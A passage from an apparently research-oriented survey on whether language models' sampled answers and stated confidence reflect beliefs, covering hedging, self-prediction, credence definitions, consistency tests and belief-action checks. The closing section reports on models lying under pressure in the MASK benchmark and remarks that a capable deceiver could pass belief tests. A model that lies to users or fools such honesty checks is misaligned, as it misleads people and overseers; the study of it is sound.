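| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

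A user can learn something from whether one of these models hedges, but much less from which hedge it chooses. For most models, the same hedge also accompanied lower sampled confidence on harder datasets, where the model was less accurate.

Liu and Cohan also gave four of the models a *MetaFaith*-style metacognitive prompt. The variation between hedges fell for all four, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the gaps within a dataset grew slightly. One would expect this if the prompt made models hedge more without choosing their hedges more selectively. It doesn't prove that the gains in *MetaFaith* came about this way, since Llama 3.1 8B is the only one of the four models that *MetaFaith* also tested.

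### Describing the range of possible answers

Kirchhof and colleagues used SelfReflect, their metric for summaries of a whole distribution, to find out whether models can describe the range of their own answers. They tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets and compared several ways of writing the summary:

- The model gives its single best answer and mentions no alternatives.
- A prompt asks the model to summarise all the answers it considers possible.
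- A prompt asks it to reason about the possible answers first and then summarise them.
- The model answers the question 10 or 20 times, then reads these answers and summarises them.

The table gives the scores for four of the larger models, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better.

| Model | Best answer | Asked for all possibilities | Reasoned first | Summarised 10 samples | Summarised 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
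| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |

A summary written without sampling was usually no better than the model's best answer alone, and often worse. Reasoning first helped only three of the 16 models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and by two points. When models summarized 20 of their samples, 15 of them produced summaries that scored better than their best answer by 4 to 8 points, a large gain for this metric. The smallest model's summary scored the same as its best answer. In a separate comparison on answers from Qwen 2.5 72B, the model's summaries of its samples scored 88 and human-written ones scored 90, which makes the model's slightly better because lower scores are better.

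The best answer is hard to beat partly because a model often has only one. Qwen 2.5 72B always gave the same answer to about half of the questions, and for those questions that answer is the ideal summary. Kirchhof and colleagues looked at how the same model's summaries went wrong when it reasoned first. The sampled answers all agreed on 54% of questions, but on about two thirds of those (36% of all questions), the summary still offered alternatives.

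Models trained to reason at length did no better. QwQ 32B scored 96 for its best answer, 105 when it reasoned and then summarised the possibilities, and 90 when it summarised 20 samples. Qwen3 32B scored 93, 96 and 85 respectively.

The summaries of samples also included the correct answer more often. A language model judged that 76.0% of them did, compared with 71.3% of the best answers. Part of this advantage may come from length, since the summaries had about twice as many characters. Sampling takes longer, at 4.5 seconds per question compared with 1.6.

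Sampling first shows that these models can describe a distribution in words once they can read the answers. It doesn't show that a model knows its own distribution, because a different model could also summarise the same 20 answers.

### Predicting how their own answers would change

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on a benchmark of nine tasks, built on questions about mathematics, programming, safety and social bias. In some tasks, a model sees a prompt and an edited version of it, and predicts whether the edit would change its answer. In others, it estimates how often it would answer a question correctly, or how often its replies would have a certain feature. Zeng and colleagues then ran the model on the prompts and compared its behaviour with its predictions.

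One test added a misleading statement to a school mathematics problem whose answer was 623. Both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that their answer would stay the same, but GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine out of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its program for a small coding task would call one of a list of built-in functions, but the program did so in only one of five samples. In its reasoning, the model had mentioned the alternative it used in the other four, but had treated it as rare.

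Raw scores can be misleading, because a model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only how often the model's answer changes overall, and call the difference skill. Among 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147, and stronger models were not consistently better at predicting whether their own answers would change.

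Skill can't exceed 1 minus the dummy predictor's score, so the ceiling is lower than the 1 that Zeng and colleagues use when they describe 0.147 as far below it. In the 5% example, even a perfect predictor would have a skill of only 0.05. The result still shows that the models' predictions contained some information about individual questions, and the errors in the examples show that the predictions could be better.

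The 18-model comparison appears to have measured actual behaviour with one sample per prompt. This is the setting that Zeng and colleagues list, although their worked examples use five or ten. For tasks that ask for a probability, a single sample does little harm on average. Let p be the true rate, q the model's prediction and m the dummy's prediction. As with the squared-error score for stated percentages, both expected losses contain the same noise term, which cancels:

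$$\big[(m-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = (m-p)^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Sampling noise affects yes-or-no predictions more. In the birth-year example, two replies to the same prompt differ with probability 1 − (0.65² + 0.25² + 0.10²), or about 0.51. With one sample of each prompt, an edit that has no effect would therefore seem to change the answer about half the time, and in those cases a model that correctly predicted no effect would be marked wrong. When Zeng and colleagues varied the number of samples for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, its average skill stayed within the margin of error. The noise may matter more for models whose answers vary more, or for a single task.

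### No access, or no habit

These failures have two obvious explanations. A model may have no usable access to its own distribution while it writes a reply, or it may have access to the distribution but does not usually report it.

A lack of habit is a good explanation for why models hedge so little without special instructions. The models that Yona and colleagues tested in 2024 never hedged until a prompt asked them to, and an instruction can't give a model new knowledge of itself. The 2026 paper on metacognition traces the habit of sounding certain to training. Base models learn from internet text that rarely expresses doubt, and post-training tends to make them even more confident. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that models hedge more readily when their answers vary, so their wording reflects that variation at least coarsely.

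But habit doesn't explain why models describe themselves badly when a prompt directly asks them to. In the tests by Kirchhof and colleagues, the models did list alternatives, but they listed too many, including ones they would hardly ever give. The same models wrote good summaries after reading their own samples, so they were able to describe a range of answers. They seem to have listed answers that were plausible in general, without being able to predict which ones they would actually produce.

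Yona and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that the problem is solvable in principle, because everything that determines a model's confidence is inside the model. The model only has to detect that its confidence is, say, 0.6 and choose a suitable hedge. It doesn't have to determine whether the answer is true. This is a good argument that training could succeed, but it doesn't show that today's models have their confidence available when they choose a hedge. An evaluator can estimate the share of answers that give 1961 by sampling, but the network may never add up all the wordings and lines of reasoning that lead to that answer before writing "probably".

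The order of the words creates a further difficulty. In "I'm fairly sure it was 1961", the model writes the hedge before it picks the year. Suppose it knows its distribution perfectly and samples the year at temperature 1. The best it can do is to choose a hedge that means 0.65, which fits if it then picks 1961, but is off by 0.40 if it picks 1962 and by 0.55 if it picks 1958. Its average gap is

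$$0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.55 = 0.155$$

so its expected faithfulness is about 0.85, even with complete self-knowledge. If it puts the hedge after the year, it can reach 1. A low score can therefore partly reflect sentence structure, which neither explanation covers. This can't account for the 2024 results, because those models took the most probable token at each step, which makes the year predictable.

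One way to test whether a model can consult its own answer distribution is to compare its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. If it can, it should have an advantage over an outsider of similar ability. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict how likely an edit was to change an answer, and found no consistent advantage. A Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, but when Qwen3-8B was paired with GPT-OSS-20B, the models did have an advantage in predicting themselves. The task concerns reactions to edits, so a model might still have some access to how sure it is of an ordinary answer. But for predictions of this kind, general ability seems to matter at least as much as being the model in question, so a stronger model may predict a weaker one better than the weaker one predicts itself.

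## Whether the distribution deserves to be called a belief

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. Someone who is 65% sure that a person was born in 1961 has a credence of 0.65 in that proposition. If a model gives 1961 in 65% of its replies, we might attribute the same credence to the model. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what could justify doing so.

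They argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence usually mean the word literally. For instance, researchers who want honest models distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated expert. That distinction makes sense only if the model has confidence of its own.

Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Small networks called probes can use a model's internal activations as it processes a sentence to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence is true, so the activations carry information about truth. But a probe would also succeed if the activations encoded desires that correlated with the truth, and its success doesn't show that the model stores degrees of confidence. Even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may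 give the wrong numbers.

### From "yes" to a credence

One way to measure a credence is to ask a yes-or-no question and look at the probabilities of the possible replies. Suppose someone asks a model whether a person was born in 1961, and the probabilities are as follows:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other ways of saying yes | 0.10 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.25 |
| "Probably" | 0.10 |
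| Anything else | 0.05 |

Keeling and Street examine three rules for turning such numbers into a credence and reject all three. The simple principle sets the credence equal to the probability of "Yes", which is 0.50 here. It leaves out the probability of other words that mean the same thing, such as "sure" or "absolutely".

The additive principle includes those words and gives 0.60. But models also give some probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no add up to less than 1 (0.85 in the example).

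The normalised principle divides the total for yes by the combined total for yes and no, which gives 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. This removes "triangle", but it also removes "probably", which expresses an attitude to the question. Keeling and Street see no principled reason to count "yes" because of its meaning and then ignore "probably". Including "probably" is also difficult, because the probability of the word and the confidence it expresses are on different scales. There is no obvious way to combine a 60% chance of "yes" with a 10% chance of "probably".

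Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the same ratio as the right definition of a model's credence:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent to p, and ds(p) is the total probability of all replies that dissent from it. Both totals exclude hedged replies because a model should say "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and we can check this only if credence is defined independently of the hedges. The faithfulness score also relies on this independence.

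This is a good reason to keep hedges out of the definition, but excluding them can leave very few replies to measure. If a model answers "probably" 90% of the time, "yes" 9% and "no" 1%, the formula gives a credence of 0.90 based on a tenth of the model's replies.

Hofweber and colleagues call what the formula measures "revealed belief", because it depends entirely on how the model answers questions. The formula would give the wrong result for a model that could lie by asserting the opposite of what it believes.

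### Objections that also apply to sampled answers

Sampling answers to an open question avoids some of these problems. An evaluator can group replies by meaning, so that synonyms count as the same answer, and count irrelevant replies separately. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary so that the evaluator's settings don't distort each answer's share.

Even then, they find no mechanism that would make the shares match the model's credences. A person who is 65% sure the answer is 1961 and has to name a year will say 1961 every time, because it is their best guess. Their answers would reveal the 65% only if they chose years at random in proportion to their credences. Similarly, a model that replies "probably 1961" 20 times out of 20 gives 1961 a share of 1, even though each reply expresses doubt.

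Nakkiran and colleagues' argument from the log loss offers a partial mechanism for base models. It explains why an answer's share of the samples matches how often such answers are right, but not why the share would match a degree of confidence inside the model. Treating the share as a credence is even less secure for post-trained models, because rewards for right answers favour giving the best guess every time.

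Sampled shares also depend on how the question is worded. Keeling and Street point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, and the same applies to sampled shares. One could combine the answers to many wordings, but Keeling and Street note that this would need its own justification. Someone would have to decide which wordings to include and how to weight them.

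A spread of answers can also come from an ambiguous question. Suppose two people share a name, and one was born in 1961 and the other in 1962. A model might know both birth years and vary only in which person it takes the question to be about. An evaluator can test for this by adding a detail that identifies the person, such as an occupation. If the spread disappears, the model was probably not in doubt about the year.

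The possibility that the model is imitating many speakers is harder to rule out. If 65% of the documents in the training data that mention the year say 1961 and 25% say 1962, a good predictor of text will produce roughly the same split. The shares then resemble a poll of authors, and a poll in which 65% choose 1961 doesn't show that anyone is 65% sure, because each author might be certain. Good calibration doesn't exclude this explanation, since the majority may be right about 65% of the time when authors split this way.

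### Whether the model aims at the truth

Hofweber and colleagues make a more basic objection, that base models, which are trained only on text, generally have no beliefs, even if they represent the world accurately. In their view, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Imagining is different, because there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a head chef when you aren't. When a model is trained only on text, the standard for its internal states is how well they help to predict text. A false representation of the world can meet that standard, so it isn't defective in the way that a false belief is.

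Other training can supply the missing aim of truth. Human raters can reward truthful replies, a camera can connect the model to its surroundings, or developers can choose training text because it is true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe is true, which may not connect the model closely enough to the truth.

A system that aims at the truth also needs coherent credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the year is 1961 and 0.5 that it isn't. If the year is 1961, its two Brier scores add up to 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. If it isn't, they add up to 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, which is lower, and therefore better, in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that does better whatever the facts are. This is a reason for coherence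 only if the system aims at accuracy. A base model that has learned from contradictory text might assent to both a claim and its negation without failing at its task.

If this account is right, the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested have the weakest claim to beliefs, even though their answer shares were the best calibrated. Post-trained models have a better claim, but their shares are often overconfident. The account depends, however, on what a model's internal states are for, which we can't determine by counting its replies. Experiments can still test whether the shares behave as a belief should when the context changes or the model has to make a choice.

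### Asking again in the same conversation

Resampling only in fresh contexts can't show whether a model would stick to its answer within a conversation. Suppose that two models each give 1961 in 65% of fresh contexts and 1962 in the rest. When someone asks for the year repeatedly in one conversation, one model switches at random between the two years, while the other repeats whichever year it gave first.

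*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) proposes a test that uses such sequences. A coherent reasoner shouldn't change its mind, on average, because of data it made up. The paper's example is a drug trial with 100 patients in which only 50 results are available, so the company has a model invent the other 50. The invented results contain no new evidence about the drug. If adding them shifts the model's prediction on average, the model has created knowledge out of nothing, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

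The formal condition is the martingale property. Let θₙ be the model's probability for 1961 after it has already given n answers, A₁ to Aₙ, in the same context. The property holds if, for every n and k,

$$E[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \dots, A_n] = \theta_n$$

The probability may rise or fall in any particular conversation, but the changes must average to zero. This is easy to check after the first answer when only two answers are possible. Each model in the table starts with a probability of 0.65 for 1961, so the average gives a weight of 0.65 to conversations in which its first answer was 1961 and 0.35 to those in which it was 1962.

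| Behaviour | Probability of 1961 after answering 1961 | Probability of 1961 after answering 1962 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its earlier answer | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Always repeats its earlier answer | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Leans towards its earlier answer | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Tends to switch | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Only the model that tends to switch violates the property at this step. The other three pass, although they behave very differently. For example, a model that ignores its earlier answers treats each reply as an independent random draw, while one that always repeats itself acts as if its first reply had settled the question. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which kind of uncertainty a model has, but the sequences of answers provide evidence about it.

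Falck and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, on simple artificial data. In one experiment, they showed each model 50 outcomes of a biased coin and let it generate more. Most models passed when they generated 25 outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

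Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, and they recorded the model's exact probability for each option at every step. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Drift in the average shows that the martingale property fails, but a steady average doesn't prove that it holds, because shifts after different earlier answers can cancel out.

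The drift became much smaller when Kim and colleagues first drew five answers in fresh contexts and put these "seed answers" into the prompt. Seeding also reduced the drift for a second model, OLMo 3 7B, in a test on 50 questions from three benchmarks. Kim and colleagues suggest that a list of earlier answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. Without seeds, the model has to build that list itself before its probabilities settle.

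The paper describes the distribution a model settles on as the model's true belief. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, which gives a reason to doubt this description.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |

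Without seeds, the repeated answers were much less accurate than direct ones. It would be strange if the model's true belief were so much worse than its direct answers, so the instruction more likely changed the task. The prompt included a sample output with a mixture of letters, which Kim and colleagues say the models used only as a guide to the format. But a request for a long series of answers could easily lead a model to vary them.

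Seeding restored the accuracy, probably because the seeds are ordinary answers from fresh contexts. The experiment supports the usual advice to resample in fresh contexts, since the model was accurate in one long context only after it was given those answers.

Greater stability didn't reliably improve calibration either. Compared with direct answers, repeated answers with five seeds lowered the expected calibration error from 0.25 to 0.13 on TinyMMLU, left it unchanged at 0.13 on AI2-ARC, and raised it from 0.11 to 0.20 on CommonsenseQA. Kim and colleagues accept that a model can be consistent with itself and still badly calibrated.

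### Adding an irrelevant sentence

If a model has a settled view of someone's birth year, a passing remark about birthdays shouldn't change it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested this by putting a sentence on the same topic, but with no bearing on the answer, in front of each question. A question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, followed the remark that artists can release an EP in any year of their career. (Contexts that push a model towards a false answer are a different kind of test.)

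For each question, Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to prompts with added sentences, which GPT-4.1 wrote. They then calculated a score called cross-contextual consistency, or C3:

$$C3 = 1 - D(P, P')$$

P is the distribution of answers to the original question, P′ is the distribution with the added sentences, and D is a distance between 0 and 1. Suppose the shares of the answers 1961, 1962 and 1958 change from 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. If D is the amount of probability that has moved, D is 0.20, so C3 is 0.80. Wu and colleagues mainly use a more flexible distance called maximum mean discrepancy, which can also compare longer texts by their features.

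They tested 16 models on six benchmarks covering arithmetic (SVAMP), common sense, statistics, biographies (FActScore), short factual questions and programming (HumanEval). The table shows how well three scores separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC and averaged over the models. Plain resampling repeats the prompt, while paraphrasing rewords the question.

| Benchmark | Plain resampling | Paraphrasing | C3 |
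|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| HumanEval | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

C3 did best on all six benchmarks, though its gain over plain resampling was 0.02 or less on the statistics questions and the biographies. It also had the lowest calibration error on all six. On SimpleQA Verified, the error was 0.17, compared with 0.39 for plain resampling, so many answers that were stable under one prompt changed when an irrelevant sentence was placed before the question. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing did worse because a model that rewords a question sometimes changes its meaning, whereas an added sentence leaves the question intact.

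A model can have a high C3 without being confident. If it is split 65 to 35 between two years both with and without the added sentences, the distributions are identical and C3 should be 1. In practice, two samples of 30 answers from the same distribution will differ by chance, and they will differ more when the answers are more spread out. With a 65 to 35 split, the larger share differs between samples by about 0.10 on average, but if the model always gives the same answer, the difference is zero. Unless the distance measure corrects for this, C3 partly measures how spread out the answers are, which may be one reason it predicts accuracy.

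Answers can also be stable and wrong. Wu and colleagues averaged the results for each question over the 16 models and found that many questions in the statistics benchmark had stable answers but low accuracy. On many HumanEval tasks, the models usually succeeded but changed their answers when the context changed. The researchers take this pattern as a possible sign that models had memorised solutions, though other kinds of sensitivity to the prompt could also produce it.

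For the belief distribution, the changes in the answer shares matter more than the AUROC. If an irrelevant sentence moves the share of answers giving 1961 from 0.65 to 0.45, each number describes how the model answers in one context, not simply what it believes about the year. An evaluator who wants to attribute something more stable to the model should report how much the share varies across several irrelevant changes to the context.

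### Whether a stated belief explains a choice

Beliefs normally affect what people do. According to the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. On this view, a model's choices are evidence about its beliefs whatever is happening inside it.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test whether a model's stated probability accounts for its decisions. They show a model a patient's data and ask how likely a disease is. In a separate context, they show it the same data and ask what it would do. It can diagnose the disease, rule it out, or decline to decide. If the stated probability p summarises everything the model has inferred about the disease, its action a should contain no further information about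 the patient's true condition θ:

$$\Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p)$$

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 have it, and doesn't diagnose it in the other 60, of whom 10 have it. The disease rate is 50% among the patients it diagnosed and 17% among the rest, even though it gave them all the same probability. The model must have used information about the patients that was not reflected in its stated 30%.

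The test doesn't require knowing how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. A cautious agent and a reckless one will choose differently at a 30% probability of disease, but each one's choice should depend on the patient only through that probability, apart from some random variation. Yamin and colleagues prove this for a broad class of agents that roughly maximise the expected value of their actions, assuming that an action's value depends only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease. If a model were more willing to diagnose older patients for reasons unrelated to their probability of disease, its choices could fail the test even if it had no hidden belief about who is ill.

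Yamin and colleagues applied the test to GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four tasks involving heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To see how much this mattered, they predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, then added the model's action and measured how much the squared error fell. The average reduction was about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal effort, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

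Yamin and colleagues describe the gaps as small for the strongest models. That is fair for the averages but less so for heart disease, where the reductions were 10% for GPT-5 with high effort, 18% for GPT-5 with minimal effort and 22% for DeepSeek R1.

Random noise in the stated probability could explain part of the failure. Suppose a model's usual estimate for a patient is 0.30, but it says 0.25 in one context and 0.35 in another. Its choice in a separate context will tend to reflect the usual estimate, so the choice will contain information that a single report lacks. Averaging several reports would reduce the noise and show how much of the failure remains.

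The tests also checked whether the model shifts towards actions that make more sense for an ill patient as the stated probability of disease rises. The results clearly supported this in nine of the 16 combinations, were inconclusive in six, and showed a violation in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever.

A model can pass both kinds of test without having the belief it reports. A model that stated a random probability and then acted at random would pass the first test, because its actions would contain no information about the patient. A sufficiently capable deceiver could pass both. Yamin and colleagues therefore regard a pass as a failure to refute the stated belief. A model's stated beliefs can also guide its choices but break the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues compared each model's overall estimate of the probability of disease with the weighted average of its estimates for different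 groups of patients. The two often disagreed, including for models whose choices fitted their stated beliefs fairly well.

### Whether one number is enough

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat each reply as a noisy sign of an underlying belief, and estimate that belief by combining many kinds of reply. They gave nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

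Each case had 16 prompts about the same unknown fact: one for a numerical probability, two for a rating on a scale, and 13 for a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a bet that wins r points if an event with probability p happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if pr > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1). With r = 2, this is equivalent to an instruction to act whenever the probability is above one third.

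Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1 for each case that could account for all 16 replies. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), α makes the action more or less likely overall, and β, which must be positive, determines how sharply the choice depends on the belief. They estimated z from some of a model's replies and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked a pair of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the replies. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also reacted more to wording, often requiring a higher probability for a bet than for an equivalent decision in other terms, whereas this effect had largely disappeared in the strongest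 models.

The stated probability alone captured most of this information, and in the best models it recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from all the replies except the one they were predicting. They measure predictive power as the share of pairs ranked correctly minus 0.5, the share expected by chance. If the belief inferred from the other replies ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranked 87%, the ratio would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

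This is good evidence that someone who wants to predict a strong model's decisions can ask it one question about probability instead of using a long series of prompts. But it doesn't show that one question can replace resampling, because z is not an answer frequency. Smolin and Wilder never estimate how often a model repeats an answer to the same prompt. They set the scale of z by assuming that the stated probability equals z on average. If a model inflated all its stated probabilities in the same way, z would be inflated too, and could still predict the model's decisions just as well. One could detect the inflation only by comparing the point at which the model acts with the threshold it was told to use.

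Under the formula for decisions, a frequency and a belief agree when α = 0 and β = 1. The probability of the action is then exactly z, so a model with a belief of 0.65 would choose the action 65% of the time. With β = 5, it would do so about 96% of the time. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to acting on a fixed threshold, which corresponds to a large β. Their repeated decisions would therefore be nearly unanimous even when the belief is well short of certainty. A person who always gives their best guess would show the same pattern. This is evidence against treating choice frequencies in strong models as degrees of belief.

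Resampling is still the direct way to find out how a model would answer another time, and it can reveal rival answers, such as 1962, that a single percentage for 1961 leaves out. But resampling and stated confidence can't replace each other. If a model's stated confidence in 1961 is 70% but it gives that year in every reply, the 70% may describe its belief well and its answer distribution badly.

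It also matters whether the belief belongs to the model in general or to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Reasoning from another conversation about the same case still helped to predict the model's replies, but reasoning from the same conversation usually helped more, sometimes much more. Resampling with fresh reasoning averages over these differences between conversations.

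## Experiments in which models are led to say what they do not believe

In most of the experiments so far, the model had no reason to give anything but its best answer. In other experiments, researchers give the model a reason to say something false, then check whether it does. Suppose the person in the birth-year example is an actor who claims to be six years younger than he is, and his publicist has a model answer reporters' questions. The model tells a reporter that the actor was born in 1968. He was actually born in 1962, so the statement is false, but the model may believe it.

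A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to believe. An evaluator therefore needs separate evidence of what the model believes before calling the reply a lie. One way to get it is to resample the model's answers under a neutral prompt, which asks the question plainly and gives no reason to mislead. In the example, all 20 neutral replies were 1961, 1962 or 1958, and none was 1968.

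The comparison is with the model's own neutral answers, not with the facts, so a true statement can count as a lie:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Verdict (true year 1962) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1961 | 1961 | Honest error |
| Always 1961 | 1968 | Lie |
| Always 1961 | 1962 | Lie, although it is true |
| Always 1962 | 1962 | Honest and right |
| Mixed | Any year | None, because there is no settled belief |

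Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, instead compare how often a model is wrong when asked normally and when told to lie. They selected questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong less than 10% of the time normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced its false answers to about the normal error rate. The model evidently still had the right answer available when it lied, unlike in an honest error. But this measure treats the correct answer as the belief, so it would count the lie in the table's third row as truthful.

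### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared models' pressured statements with their neutral answers in 1,500 situations. People wrote the pressure prompts, which ask for things like invented statistics, disinformation or the rest of a draft that already contains a falsehood. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claim to present new evidence, because these might change what the model believes. For each situation, they follow four steps:

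1. Send the pressure prompt and record what the model states.
2. Ask a neutral question about the same fact three times.
3. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, ask two more questions about related details.
4. Have a judge model convert each reply into a definite value, such as a year, and compare the values with a program.

If the neutral answers are inconsistent, or the model doesn't know, the benchmark records "no belief" and the reply can't count as a lie. Evasive replies don't count as lies either. One of the six types of situation has no belief questions, because the prompt supplies the facts. The benchmark doesn't check each reply for an intent to mislead, because the situations are designed to imply that intent. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

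The table gives results for six of about 30 models, as percentages of all situations. Another column shows how often a model lied at least once in ten runs of the same pressure prompt.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Lied at least once in ten runs | Belief correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 44.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
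| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 67.4 | 71.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

Llama 3.2 1B lied least, but 73% of its results were neither honest nor lies. MASK's headline honesty score is 1 minus the lie rate, so this model scores 87% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 73%. Reading the honest and lying columns together is safer.

The same problem affects the comparison between small and large models. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the model's beliefs and −0.60 with the honesty score. Larger models give consistent neutral answers more often, so they have more opportunities to be counted as lying. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases with no belief, the negative correlation weakened, and it disappeared for the ten-run version. In a forum post about *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are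 confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it declines.

They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied in its pressured replies, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasions. This supports the verdicts, although it relies on the model describing itself correctly.

### How strict the belief check should be

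Three matching answers are weak evidence of a settled belief. A birth year is a number, so the two related questions don't apply, and the model in the example passes if it gives the same year three times:

$$0.65^3 + 0.25^3 + 0.10^3 \approx 0.29$$

The model would pass the check 29% of the time, although a third of its replies contradict its most common answer. Suppose that pressure has no effect on it, so that it answers the reporter as it would anyone else. After three neutral answers of 1961, it would give the reporter a different year 35% of the time, and the benchmark would count each of those answers as a lie. Over all attempts, including those in which the model fails the check, the benchmark would wrongly count a lie about 11% of the time.

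The problem is worse in the ten-run version. If the check has recorded 1961 as the model's belief and the model gives that year 65% of the time, the chance of at least one different year in ten replies is 1 − 0.65^10, or about 99%. Even a model that gives one year 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving a different one at least once in ten runs. Some of the increase between the two lying columns may therefore be ordinary variation. The effect is probably smaller for widely documented facts, which make up a good part of MASK, because strong models should vary little on them.

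A stricter rule would exclude more unsettled beliefs, but it could also exclude settled ones. The table shows how often two models would pass each of four rules.

| Rule | Birth-year model (65%, 25%, 10%) | Model that gives one answer 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 agree | 29% | 86% |
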